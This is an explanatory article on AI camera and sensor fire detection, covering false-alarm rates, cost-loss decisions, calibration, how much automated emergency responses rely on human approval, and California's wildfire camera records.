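# Fire detection and spread prediction with cameras and connected sensors: reliability and the risks of automated emergency response

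## How fire detection, forecasting and automatic response fit together

Automatic fire detection uses instruments and software to find fires without relying on a person to notice them. Inside buildings, the usual instrument is the smoke detector. Outdoors, people in lookout towers watched for fires for much of the twentieth century. The United States had more than 8,000 towers by 1930, but only a few hundred are still staffed, according to Callaway's *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control* (2026). Satellites have detected fires since 1980. More recently, fire agencies and electric utilities have installed cameras that send images to a computer vision detector, a model that marks flame or smoke in an image and gives each mark a confidence score. Internet of Things (IoT) sensors are small devices that measure heat, smoke, gas or particles and report their readings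 over a radio or wired link.

Fire detection is now often the first part of a larger system in which software forecasts where a fire will go and a machine can send an alert, change an exit sign, release water or gas, or launch a drone. Some of these components use artificial intelligence, while others, such as ordinary sprinkler heads, do not. All of them sometimes fail or make errors. Sending a drone to inspect a cloud mistaken for smoke wastes a few minutes, but a false evacuation order can make a whole town leave home. The central design question is therefore which actions a machine may take on its own and which should wait for a person.

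### From sensor to action

Six steps lead from the first sign of a fire to a response: sensing, detection, confirmation, forecast, decision and action. The response to the Diamond Fire, which started in Arizona's Coconino National Forest in March 2026, included most of them. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes how a camera supplied images (sensing) and a model flagged something in them that resembled smoke (detection). Human analysts ruled out cloud and dust (confirmation) and alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire before it passed 7 acres (2.8 hectares).

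They mention no forecast, and a fire that crews can reach while it is small may not need one. For a larger fire, detection alone gives responders little basis for deciding what to do. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND points out in the same article that even after a correct detection, someone must still decide whether to send help at once, keep watching or consider evacuation. *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a page from California's state fire agency, CAL FIRE, lists camera aircraft and an information system that map a fire's behaviour in real time so that responders can judge the threat.

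Machines can also help confirm a fire. California's camera network compares the views from several cameras and checks the location before it sends an alert, according to The Malibu Times' *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*. *ForestProtector* (2025) describes a smaller system that uses IoT sensors. In an outdoor test in La Paz, Bolivia, researchers placed gas sensors three metres from a central unit and moved a burning wheelbarrow towards them. The controller turned a camera towards the fire in about 0.82 seconds, and a second model confirmed the smoke. The hand-over from sensor to camera worked, but a three-metre test is very different from forest conditions, and the cheap gas sensors were highly sensitive only to gas close by.

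Even a correct detection may call for no response. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026) reports that staff in California's command centres have to distinguish wildfires from fog and from farmers' controlled burning of crop waste. The crop fires are real, so people may disagree about whether detecting one counts as a false alarm.

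### What a fire gives off, and what each instrument misses

In the textbook order, a fire produces gas first, then smoke, heat and flame. As a material heats up, it breaks down chemically and releases gases and vapours, including carbon monoxide (CO), hydrogen and volatile organic compounds (VOCs, carbon-based vapours). Particles follow and form visible smoke. The air warms noticeably only once the fire releases more heat, and open flame adds ultraviolet and infrared radiation. In *Chemical Sensor Systems and Associated Algorithms for Fire Detection*, Fonollosa, Solórzano and Marco (2018) base their case for gas sensors on this order, though they claim it only for certain types of fire.

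No single signal comes first in every fire. *Distance-Based Analysis of Early Fire Indicators on a New Indoor Laboratory Dataset* (2023) reports on four kinds of small fire in a 7 by 10 metre test room with nine sensor nodes: smouldering beech wood, smouldering cotton wicks, an overloaded electric cable and a group of candles. In the cable and cotton fires, small particles crossed their alarm level before CO and hydrogen did. Hydrogen took 2 to 9 minutes to cross its alarm level with cotton and up to half an hour with wood. Contrary to the textbook order, the first signal from the candles was ultraviolet light from the flame, which no other fire produced. Air temperature stayed between 24 and 28 °C throughout and never crossed its alarm level. These times run from the start of heating, so they compare signals and do not predict how fast an alarm would sound. The paper also cites earlier work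 by Krüger and colleagues, who found that smouldering wood and plastics gave off hydrogen before detectable CO or smoke.

| Instrument | Responds to | Typical delay | Blind spots and false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO sensor | Gas from incomplete burning | Early in many smouldering fires | Clean-burning flames; furnace exhaust, some vapours |
| Photoelectric smoke detector | Light that larger particles scatter | Half an hour to hours in smouldering fires | Liquid fires with little smoke; steam, dust |
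| Ionization smoke detector | Small particles that weaken a current through ionized air | Short in flaming fires, longer in smouldering ones | Some smouldering fires; cooking fumes, steam, dust |
| Heat detector | Hot air at the ceiling | Long; usually after flames appear | Smouldering fires |
| Flame detector | Ultraviolet or infrared radiation | Very short once flame is in view | Smouldering fires; anything that blocks the view |
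| Camera with computer vision | Visible smoke or flame | Time for smoke to rise into view, plus up to two minutes between sweeps | Hills, faint smoke; fog, cloud, dust |
| Satellite | Heat seen from orbit | Hours between passes in low orbit | Small fires, from high orbit |

*Supplementary Questions and Answers Clarifying "Detector Sensitivity and Siting Requirements for Dwellings"* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports results from house tests in the 1970s. In 23 smouldering fires, the first photoelectric alarm sounded after an average of about 32 minutes and the first ionization alarm after about 41. In flaming fires, the ionization alarms sounded about two and a half minutes before the photoelectric ones. In every fire in that series, heat detectors went off well after conditions had become untenable.

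Photoelectric alarms did much worse in a Norwegian series of nine smouldering mattress fires in a small bedroom, summarized by Fonollosa and colleagues. They typically took two to three hours to sound, and in three fires they never did. In four of the six fires in which they sounded, a sleeper would already have inhaled an incapacitating dose of CO. Detectors that combined smoke and CO sensing sounded in all nine fires before the dose reached that level. The gap between half an hour and three hours suggests that delay depends on the fuel and the room as much as on the detector.

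Coverage is the main limit on outdoor detection. ALERTCalifornia, the university programme that runs the state's cameras, gives their range as 60 miles (97 km) on a clear day, but the range for reliably detecting a small plume is shorter. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), which argues for drones over fixed cameras, used a geometric model that counts a fire as detected if it starts within a set distance of a camera. Of 817 ignitions in 2024, the model counted 49.8% as detected at 10 km and 92.8% at 32 km. Both figures are upper limits because the model assumes that cameras detect every fire within the set distance. Satellites fill only some of the gaps. According to Callaway, those in low orbit pass over a given area three or four times a day, and those that watch one region continuously are too far away to detect small fires.

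Thermal infrared cameras generally work better through smoke than ordinary cameras. Baydemir (2026) notes in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression* that hot surfaces that are not on fire can cause false detections with thermal cameras.

### Error rates and the rarity of fire

Four numbers help describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real fires that it reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of fire-free images, clips or time periods in which it reports fire. Precision is the share of alarms that are real fires. The base rate is how common real fires are among everything the detector examines.

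A detector's average sensitivity can hide a lower detection rate for smoke alone, which is often the earliest sign of a wildfire. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two small vision models to catch 95% of images with fire or smoke. They caught more than 99% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but about 91% to 92% of those that showed smoke alone. Their false alarms included images of a foggy forest, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

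Precision depends on the other three numbers. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When fires are very rare, *b* is tiny, and even a small *f* lets false alarms outnumber real ones. Pineda and Peterson count about 1,240 cameras in the California network. At one sweep every two minutes, each camera makes 720 sweeps a day, and the network makes about 893,000. Assume a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 sweeps, a figure chosen for illustration and not measured on the network. There would then be about 89 false alerts a day. If the network detected all of the roughly 10 real fires a day, precision would be 10 out of 99, or about 10%. A detector that is right on 99.99% of fire-free sweeps would therefore be wrong in about nine of every ten alerts. Raising precision to 50% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in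 89,000.

The inputs are rough:

- **Number of fires.** CAL FIRE credits the cameras with alerts for 3,600 fires, which is ten a day if they all fell within one year, but its page states no period. KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) reports 915 fires in 2025 that the cameras found before the public did. If those were about half of all camera detections, the daily figure is nearer five and precision nearer 5%.
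- **Number of sweeps.** Infobae describes two cameras at each site, of which only one sweeps while staff steer the other by hand. That would halve both the sweeps and the false alerts and raise precision to about 18%.
- **Unit of the false-alarm rate.** The Malibu Times puts the network's load at more than 7 million images a day. One false alarm per 10,000 *images* would mean about 700 false alerts a day and a precision below 2%.

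A test with similar numbers of fire and no-fire images can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in daily use. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose AI models with simple baselines on 112 camera frames with smoke and 84 without. One baseline, which only measured how much a frame differed from an earlier one, flagged 92% of the smoky frames and 43% of the clear ones, so about three in four of its alarms were correct. At the same false-alarm rate, 893,000 sweeps a day would produce about 383,000 false alerts.

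Low precision is an old problem in buildings too, where most alarms don't use AI. Fonollosa and colleagues cite British fire authorities' figure that 53% of alarms in 2011–12 were false, at a cost of about £1 billion a year. They also cite some studies from the 1990s in which as few as 11% of alarms were real. People who hear too many false alarms are tempted to ignore or disable the detector, so low precision can also lower sensitivity.

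### When acting is worth the cost

Ten per cent precision is poor for some purposes and ample for others. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule to tell them apart, the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting prevents if the fire is real, and *p* the probability that it is. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability *p*, or *p* × L on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than *p* × L, which means:

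act when *p* > C/L

Suppose a drone flight to check a possible fire costs $200, and finding a real fire early saves $200,000 on average. (These amounts, like those for evacuation below, are invented.) The flight is worth making if the chance of a real fire is above 200/200,000, or 0.1%. An alert with a 10% chance of being real is 100 times above that threshold. Even if the false-alarm rate were ten times worse, about 1% of alerts would be real and the flight would still be worth making.

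Now suppose that evacuating a town of 10,000 people costs $5 million in lost work, transport and accidents, and prevents $20 million in deaths and injuries if the fire arrives. Evacuation is then justified only if there is more than a 25% chance that a fire will reach the town before people could otherwise get out. If 10% of raw alerts are real fires, and one real fire in twenty would reach the town that quickly, the chance after a raw alert is 0.5%. Confirmation by a person raises it to 5%, which is still too low. Only a forecast that puts the chance above 25% justifies the order, so forecasting has to come before the decision to evacuate.

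The result is sensitive to L. If evacuation prevented $100 million in harm, the threshold would drop to 5%, and confirmation alone would be about enough to justify evacuating the town. Detectors can't measure L, because it depends on how many people could get out later and on the value a society puts on their lives. C is also hard to estimate, because a false evacuation may make people slower to leave next time.

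The rule works only if *p* is reliable. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) gives the rule in the plain form above, and *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026), a paper on frost warnings, adds this condition. Reliability in this sense is usually called calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a system gives 100 alerts a probability of 30%, about 30 of them should be fires. Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision when it moves the probability across the threshold for an action. Suppose that only 3 of the 100 alerts are fires. The drone should still fly, because 3% and 30% are both far above its 0.1% threshold. But the threshold for evacuation is 25%, so the stated 30% would trigger an evacuation that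 the actual 3% rate doesn't justify.

A vision model's confidence score is not automatically a calibrated probability, and a score calibrated on one set of images can be badly wrong on another where fire is more or less common. If a model's scores are accurate on a test set in which half the images show fire, a score of 90% raises the odds of fire from even to nine to one. In the California illustration, the odds before anyone looks at the image are about 1 to 89,000. The same evidence multiplies those odds by nine, which gives a probability of about 0.01%, too low to justify sending even the drone.

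Zhao and colleagues asked six leading AI models for the probability of fire danger in 386 cases. Fires occurred in 34% of the cases, a far higher share than in the real landscape, and the prompt did not include this figure. The models' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12 to 33 percentage points on average. A baseline that used only the calendar month was off by about 4 points, though it had learned from data with the same share of fires. When the researchers added the share to the prompt, the error of the four proprietary models fell to between 2.5 and 15 points. A forecaster would not know the true share in advance, so this correction would be harder to make in practice.

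The standard fix for miscalibrated scores is recalibration. The frost paper, for example, uses past cases to fit a curve that converts each raw score into an observed frequency, with higher scores never assigned lower frequencies. Well-calibrated probabilities can still lead to poor decisions, so *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes a further check called decision calibration, which tests whether the losses a user expects based on a forecast match the losses that follow. For fire, this would mean comparing the predicted losses from drone flights, evacuations and missed fires with the actual losses.

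### How much the machine does alone

Most systems fall into one of four levels of automation. Under *advice only*, the system supplies information and a person starts any action. Under *human confirmation*, a person must approve an alarm before the system acts on it. Under a *timed veto*, the system acts unless a person stops it within a set time. Under *full automation*, the system acts with no opportunity for a person to intervene.

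One system can operate at several levels of automation at once. At Pano AI, whose cameras watch parts of 17 US states, a person reviews every alert before it goes out, KBIA reports. The alert is therefore confirmed by a human, but it is only advice to the fire agency that receives it. KTVU's *Cal Fire tests AI program for fighting wildfires* describes the same split in an early California trial, in which the software flagged an anomaly and a trained fire captain or communications operator decided what to send. Baydemir recommends a similar division for firefighting robots, in which the machines handle perception and local planning while operators keep approval, override and authority over safety. The common sprinkler head is fully automatic and contains no AI. It opens when its heat-sensitive element reaches a set temperature, most often 165 °F (74 °C).

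The difference between human confirmation and a timed veto matters when nobody responds to an alert, because the timed veto lets the action go ahead and human confirmation does not. An overloaded operator can have the same effect as an absent one. The 99 alerts a day in the earlier illustration arrive about every 15 minutes, which one person can handle. With 700 false alerts a day, a new one arrives about every two minutes. If each check takes three minutes, the operator falls behind, and a system with a two-minute veto is in practice fully automated.

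Whether to wait for a person at all is another cost-loss problem. Let D be the extra damage that a real fire does during the check, and suppose the check always gives the right answer. Acting at once costs C. Waiting costs C + D if the fire is real and nothing if it is not. Acting at once is therefore better when:

(1 − *p*) × C < *p* × D

If an alert has a 10% chance of being a real fire (*p*) and a needless drone flight costs $200 (C), launching immediately wastes $180 on average. If a few minutes' delay to a real fire does $5,000 of damage, waiting costs $500 on average, so the drone should launch without waiting. For an evacuation on a raw alert, with *p* at 0.5% and C at $5 million, acting immediately is justified only if the delay would do at least about $1 billion of damage.

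How much a delay for human approval matters varies enormously between settings. A meteorologist at Arizona's largest utility told Pineda and Peterson that its cameras give notice about 45 minutes before the first emergency call on average, so a check of a few minutes uses little of that time. A burning room leaves far less time. NIST reports that test sprinklers in flaming house fires reached their operating point 126 to 247 seconds into the test, and a two-minute wait for approval would roughly double the shorter of those times. The case for full automation is therefore strongest indoors, close to the flames.

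### Actions that can and cannot be undone

An action is reversible if stopping it restores the earlier situation with little loss or effort. Someone can recall a drone, turn a camera back or send a fire engine home. Water damage to a server room's equipment is irreversible, and so is a fatal crash on an evacuation route. Many actions fall in between. An Arizona utility uses its cameras to help decide whether to switch off power lines near a fire, according to KBIA. An operator can switch a line back on, but a patient who depended on an electric ventilator may already have been harmed. Similarly, cancelling an alert does not bring back people who have already started driving.

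A lower probability of fire is enough to justify starting a reversible action, because a false alarm causes only the harm and expense that build up before someone calls the action off. An irreversible action commits responders to its full harm and expense as soon as it starts, so a person's check is useful only if it comes first.

Waiting for human approval can also have irreversible consequences, because a fire may outgrow the first crew in the meantime. A rule against machines taking any irreversible action would prohibit automatic sprinklers. One way to reduce this conflict between speed and human review is to split the response. The system immediately starts the steps that people can call back, such as sending a drone and warning the nearest crew, while someone checks whether the rest should follow.

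## California's wildfire cameras and the people who check their alerts

The University of California San Diego runs the ALERTCalifornia camera network with CAL FIRE and several electric utilities. The network's software can stop a camera, zoom in on suspected smoke and alert a dispatch centre, but only people can send engines or aircraft. CAL FIRE began testing the software at six command centres in July 2023 and extended it to all 21 that September. DigitalPath, a company in Chico, California, developed the detection model, and the utility PG&E sponsored the early work. Most of the evidence on how well the system performs comes from these organisations, which have reasons to present it favourably.

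### One alert near Grass Valley

At 5:19 a.m. on 11 September 2023, the software flagged a possible fire on the Wolf Mountain 1 camera, near Grass Valley in the foothills of the Sierra Nevada. According to ALERTCalifornia, the first 911 call came 42 minutes later, when firefighters were already at the scene. They kept the fire, which was near a residential area, to less than a quarter of an acre (0.1 hectares). ALERTCalifornia gives no times for the steps between the alert and the firefighters' arrival, though other accounts describe how those steps normally work.

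A patrolling camera takes 12 photos on each two-minute turn (Rogers, *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*). *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025) reports that in Santa Barbara County, the second camera at each site usually stays pointed at a high-risk area that emergency managers choose. The cameras work before dawn because they pick up near-infrared light. CAL FIRE puts their range at 120 miles (193 km) on a clear night, twice their daytime range.

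DigitalPath's model then examines the photos. It is a convolutional neural network, a kind of image-recognition model that learns visual patterns from examples. According to CBS News' *Cal Fire scores successes using A.I. to spot wildfires*, it compares each new image with the last one, looking mainly for differences that resemble smoke. When it finds one, the camera stops turning and zooms in, and a red box marks the spot on a screen.

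A single camera gives only the direction of the smoke, which can be drawn on a map as a line from the camera. A second camera elsewhere gives another line, and the fire should be where the two cross. At 30 km, a one-degree error in direction moves the line sideways by about 500 metres. DigitalPath also uses overlapping views to merge alerts, so that a fire seen by several cameras produces one notification. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cautions in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that trained staff and firefighters may still have to work out the precise location.

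The alert reaches the dispatch centre with an estimated location and a percentage of certainty. There appear to be no published figures on how often alerts with a given percentage turn out to be fires, so people outside the programme can't check whether the percentage is calibrated. A trained officer looks at the camera feed, decides whether the smoke is real and sends crews if it is. The officer may also have plenty of other work. According to YubaNet, the Grass Valley command centre, one of the six in the 2023 trial, handles more than 71,000 emergency calls a year, or about 195 a day.

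### What the software mistakes for smoke

Young smoke is pale and soft-edged. It rises from one spot, grows between one photo and the next, and drifts with the wind. Several harmless things share some of these features:

- Fog and low cloud have the same colour and blurred edges as smoke, and they change shape between sweeps.
- Dust can rise in a column from a single place and then trail downwind.
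- Steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal fields in Sonoma County, forms a white plume above a fixed point. Rogers reports that the software had to learn not to report it.
- A snow blower throws a white plume into the air from one spot. Pano AI's detector once flagged one on a mountain in Colorado, as the company's chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told KBIA.
- Smoke from an industrial chimney really is smoke, so only its source shows that it is harmless. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022), a paper on a similar detector, lists it alongside cloud and fog.

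Steam from a known site is the easiest of these to deal with because it stays in one place, while dust and fog can appear anywhere. But if the software ignored the part of the image where the steam appears, it would also miss a real fire there.

CAL FIRE staff answer yes or no to each alert, and the developers use these answers to improve the model. This corrects false alarms more readily than misses, because reviewers have no reason to look at images that the model did not flag. However, the 2022 paper reports that when its detector missed smoke at first, it usually caught it after the plume had grown. In those cases, crews learn of the fire later, when it is larger.

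### Who checks an alert, and how much they reject

Before the software arrived, command-centre staff watched the camera feeds themselves, sometimes hundreds at a time, and eye fatigue was a constant concern. They now look mainly at what the model flags. KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires* describes how staff check alerts at an intelligence centre in Riverside, which receives them, as do the dispatch centres. An officer sees a red box around the suspected smoke and zooms in. If the picture is unclear, the officer can turn to other cameras, heat-detecting satellites or crews on the ground.

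The best published evidence on false alerts comes from the first two months of the trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*, the software alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone called 911. CAL FIRE confirmed 77 of them (60%) as fires, which is high precision for an event as rare as wildfire.

It probably does not describe the model's raw output. In *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*, an article for the chipmaker NVIDIA, Caulfield reports that DigitalPath's system detected 50 to 300 events a day in 2023. Even 50 a day would add up to about 3,000 events in two months, or about 860 for six of the 21 centres if events were spread evenly. Either the 128 incidents had already been filtered, or Caulfield's total includes many events outside California, since DigitalPath also processed images from other states. KESQ's account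 fits the first explanation, because it describes the software alerting a team first, with only plausible fires going forward as "anomalies" to the dispatch and intelligence centres.

Caulfield also reports that the system reduced 8 million images a day to about 100 alerts. Rogers gives 1,668 camera detections for 2024, or between four and five fires a day. If the number of alerts was still about 100 a day in 2024, the raw precision was roughly one wildfire in 20 alerts. This estimate is close to the lower results of the base-rate calculation for the network, although its inputs come from different years and possibly different sets of cameras.

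Even at that precision, the workload of confirming alerts looks manageable for staff. A hundred alerts a day spread over 21 command centres is about five per centre, and 300 would be about 14. Busy days and badly placed cameras would make the load uneven. CAL FIRE has published no review times that would show how much staff time the checks take. The Grass Valley fire gives only a loose upper limit, because the check, the dispatch and the drive all took place within 42 minutes.

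Pano AI sells a similar service to fire agencies, forestry companies and utilities. Its cameras watch 50 million acres (20 million hectares) in the United States, as well as parts of Canada and Australia. The company has people review its alerts because, Kastner told KBIA, crews in the middle of a fire season don't want false alarms. Pineda and Peterson's article, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, reports that the service costs about $50,000 per camera a year, including access to a round-the-clock intelligence centre. Pano AI told them that it detected 725 US wildfires in 2025, but did not say how many alerts its reviewers rejected or how long they took. Without the number of rejected alerts, the system's precision can't be calculated.

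Some customers check alerts again before sending crews. Washington State's Department of Natural Resources did this by looking through cameras when it received a Pano AI alert during a pilot, according to Government Technology's *Washington DNR Eyes Multiagency Camera Network to Combat Wildfires*.

People also mistake other things for smoke. Heydenfeldt describes a call to Santa Barbara County's fire department about a boat on fire off the coast. Staff looked through the cameras and saw only a thick bank of marine cloud, which the software had not flagged. Cameras can be useful for ruling out mistaken emergency calls like this one, even if they never detect a fire before the public does.

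### The 2024 and 2025 records

CAL FIRE's jurisdiction had 7,553 wildfires in 2024, according to Rogers. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before anyone called 911. Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's intelligence chief, specified to Heydenfeldt that those 636 were detected before the computer-aided dispatch system had a record of the incident. The cameras therefore gave the first warning for 38% of the fires they detected, but only 8% of all fires.

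Other reports blur this distinction. Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) credits the system with detecting 22% of fires on land under state responsibility before the 911 call. But 22% is almost certainly the share that the cameras detected at all (1,668 of 7,553). The error makes early detection look more than two and a half times as common as it was. UC San Diego's *Watching for Wildfire* uses the phrase "30% Faster than 911", which could refer to a share of fires or to time saved.

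The record for 2025 is less clear because two figures attributed to SeLegue differ. He told SecurityInfoWatch that the system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires that year and that more than half of the alerts came before any 911 report, which means over 1,800 early detections. KBIA, however, cites him as saying that the cameras detected 915 fires before members of the public reported them. The encyclopedia entry *2025 California wildfires* lists 8,036 fires in the state that year.

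| Year | Camera detections | Before the first public report | Share of all fires | Source of camera figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 | 8% | Rogers |
| 2025 | 3,600 | More than 1,800 | More than 22% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| 2025 | Not given | 915 | 11% | KBIA |

The figures may cover different land. In *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention and cutting-edge firefighting technology*, California's Office of Emergency Services credits the cameras with finding over 900 fires "on state lands" before 911 calls. Both figures could be right if the 915 fires were all on state land and the 3,600 included federal and local land. That would require nearly 900 more early detections outside state land.

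Alternatively, the 3,600 may include fires in which the cameras only helped with the response. SecurityInfoWatch also describes it as the number of incidents in which the network "supported response efforts", which could include fires that staff watched after somebody had called. The 915 might then be just over half of a smaller number of true detections, perhaps 1,800, a modest rise from 1,668 in 2024.

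StateScoop's *California officials highlight AI, FireSat and predictive technologies* gives 915 as the number of cameras with AI. This is probably a mistake, since KBIA and Cal OES both describe 915 as a number of fires. No published explanation reconciles 915 with 3,600. By either figure, the cameras gave the first warning of only a minority of California's fires in 2025.

### Where the cameras help least

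Craig Clements, who directs a fire weather laboratory at San José State University, told Rogers that cameras cannot see through mountains and will miss a fire that starts at the bottom of a canyon. SeLegue told Firehouse that the 1,200 cameras cover 80% to 85% of the state, and that overlapping coverage of the whole state would take about 2,000.

How much of this coverage is useful depends on how far away a camera can detect a small plume. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* found that 83.5% of the 2024 ignitions in its data were within 20 km of a camera, but only 18.5% were within 5 km. SeLegue's figure is therefore roughly what we would expect if cameras could reliably detect smoke about 20 km away and no hills blocked the view. The comparison is loose because he described land area and the study counted ignitions.

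Cameras also add little where many people live, and are most useful in remote country and at night. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, residents with mobile phones reported fires almost as soon as they began, according to Rogers. Kalfus reports in *Calif. FD receives first wildfire notification from AI-detection camera* that, until December 2024, populous Orange County had not received an AI alert for a vegetation fire that nobody had phoned in. That first alert was for a fire in a remote canyon at about two in the morning.

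Utilities buy cameras partly because their power lines cross a lot of thinly populated land. Arizona Public Service had nearly 40 cameras operating in spring 2026 and planned to have 71 by the end of the summer. Xcel Energy had installed 126 in Colorado and aimed to have cameras in seven of the eight states it serves by the end of the year.

Pineda and Peterson note that the cameras are not very useful when hurricane-force winds intensify a fire and rapidly shift the flames, as happened in Los Angeles. The cameras may detect such a fire promptly, but a few extra minutes help little if the fire spreads faster than the first crews can respond and aircraft cannot fly.

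Even in calm weather, people still have to decide how to respond to a detected fire, as Patrick Roberts of RAND pointed out. The camera can help them decide. Staff who see a large column of smoke can add engines to the first dispatch before anyone reaches the fire, SeLegue told Firehouse.

### Whether earlier alerts make fires smaller

Operators usually cite examples of fires that stayed small after an alert. In July 2023, an alert shortly before 3 a.m. sent crews to a fire on Mount Laguna in San Diego County, and they stopped it at 10 feet by 10 (3 metres by 3). The battalion chief who received the alert told the Los Angeles Times that without it the fire would probably have reached hundreds of acres by morning. In July 2025, an alert at 2:33 a.m. led crews to a fire near Auburn that stayed within 30 feet by 30.

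These fires, like the one near Grass Valley, began at night, when few people are awake to notice smoke, so the time saved was unusually long. But fires tend to spread more slowly in cool, damp night air, and some of these might have stayed small anyway. Officials are also more likely to publicise an early alert that ended well than one that made no difference.

*The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026) gives the largest estimate of damage avoided. Firefighters contained the 2023 Trotter Fire in Kern County at 52 acres (21 hectares), and Neal Driscoll, who founded ALERTCalifornia, estimates that it might have reached nearly 4,000 acres (1,600 hectares) without the cameras. The estimate could be right, but it is weak evidence because Mori gives no method for it and wrote the article for Microsoft, which is contributing $5 million in money and services to the programme.

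CAL FIRE aims to keep 95% of fires to 10 acres (4 hectares) or less, and Firehouse reports that the agency meets this target. But the target already existed when the software trial began in 2023, and without comparable figures from earlier years, nobody can tell whether the cameras contributed. The percentage also gives little information about the few fires that grow larger and do most of the damage.

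There is much better evidence that some alerts come before the first call than that earlier alerts make fires smaller. CAL FIRE has compared the time of the alert with the time of the first call for hundreds of fires. Arizona Public Service's average lead of 45 minutes would overstate the benefit if it left out fires that people reported before the cameras did, and the utility has not explained how it calculated the figure. To test whether earlier alerts lead to smaller fires, researchers would have to compare fires that cameras detected first with others that started in similar weather, vegetation and terrain, at a similar time of day and distance from a fire station. Because cameras were installed gradually, researchers could also compare the same areas before and after coverage began.

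Independent evaluations are scarce. In May 2025, the GAO said the effectiveness of wildfire detection technologies was still being assessed. *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010), produced for Australia's Bushfire Cooperative Research Centre, long predates DigitalPath's model. The drone study is independent of ALERTCalifornia, but it measured the distance from fires to cameras, not whether the cameras detected them. During the 2023 trial, Driscoll said the sample was too small to draw conclusions, according to ThePrint. Lu, in Scientific American, describes smaller fires as a hope, although Driscoll told her that response times had fallen dramatically.

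A newer model may widen the lead over emergency calls. In preliminary work with Microsoft, it detected fires up to 10 to 30 minutes earlier than the existing software, according to UC San Diego's *New collaboration expands capabilities and enhances natural disaster resilience*. If that holds up in daily use, the existing software has been missing some smoke until long after it became visible. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the new model, which matters because a detector can often gain time by reacting to fainter signs, and this produces more false alerts.

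NVIDIA's *From Embers to Algorithms* notes that putting out more fires while they are small lets vegetation build up, which can feed larger fires later. DigitalPath and UC San Diego are exploring the use of laser maps of the landscape to find places where crews could deliberately burn off some of that vegetation.

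## Cutting false alarms with thresholds, repeated frames and extra sensors

A camera network that examines hundreds of thousands of images a day needs a false-alarm rate far below 1% for most of its alerts to be real. The vision models described below get nowhere near that rate on single images without missing many fires. Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, waiting until smoke appears in several images, or checking for agreement from another kind of sensor. These methods can also lead to missed fires or delayed alerts, and extra sensors have their own faults.

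### Setting the alarm threshold

A vision detector may mark several boxes in one image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the system has to make one decision per image. It usually raises an alarm if the highest box score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold removes low-scoring false alarms but also causes the system to miss some faint real smoke.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* tested two small public models, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on the 4,306 test images in D-Fire, a public collection of pictures with fire, smoke, both or neither. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Someone who replaced YOLOv5s with YOLOv8n and kept the same threshold would roughly double the number of missed images, and would need labelled images to discover the increase.

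The paper's remedy is to choose a tolerable miss rate and derive the threshold from it. The developer runs the model on *n* images that do contain fire or smoke and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerable miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where:

*k* = α × (*n* + 1), rounded down

Half of the D-Fire test set contains about 1,150 images with fire or smoke, so a 5% target puts the threshold at the 57th lowest score. If a new fire image resembles the ones in the sample, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls below the 57th is at most 5%. Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction.

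The paper set thresholds on a random half of the images, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The table gives the average results for these calibrated thresholds and the results for two common fixed thresholds.

| Threshold | YOLOv8n: missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
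| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Calibrated for 10% missed | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Calibrated for 5% missed | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Calibrated for 1% missed | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

YOLOv8n typically needed a threshold of 0.277 to meet the 5% target, and YOLOv5s needed 0.420. Tightening the target to 1% multiplied false alarms by four or five. In some of the hardest images, such as a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset, the model drew no box. These images score zero, so no useful threshold can recover them, and the threshold has to be very low to catch nearly all the others.

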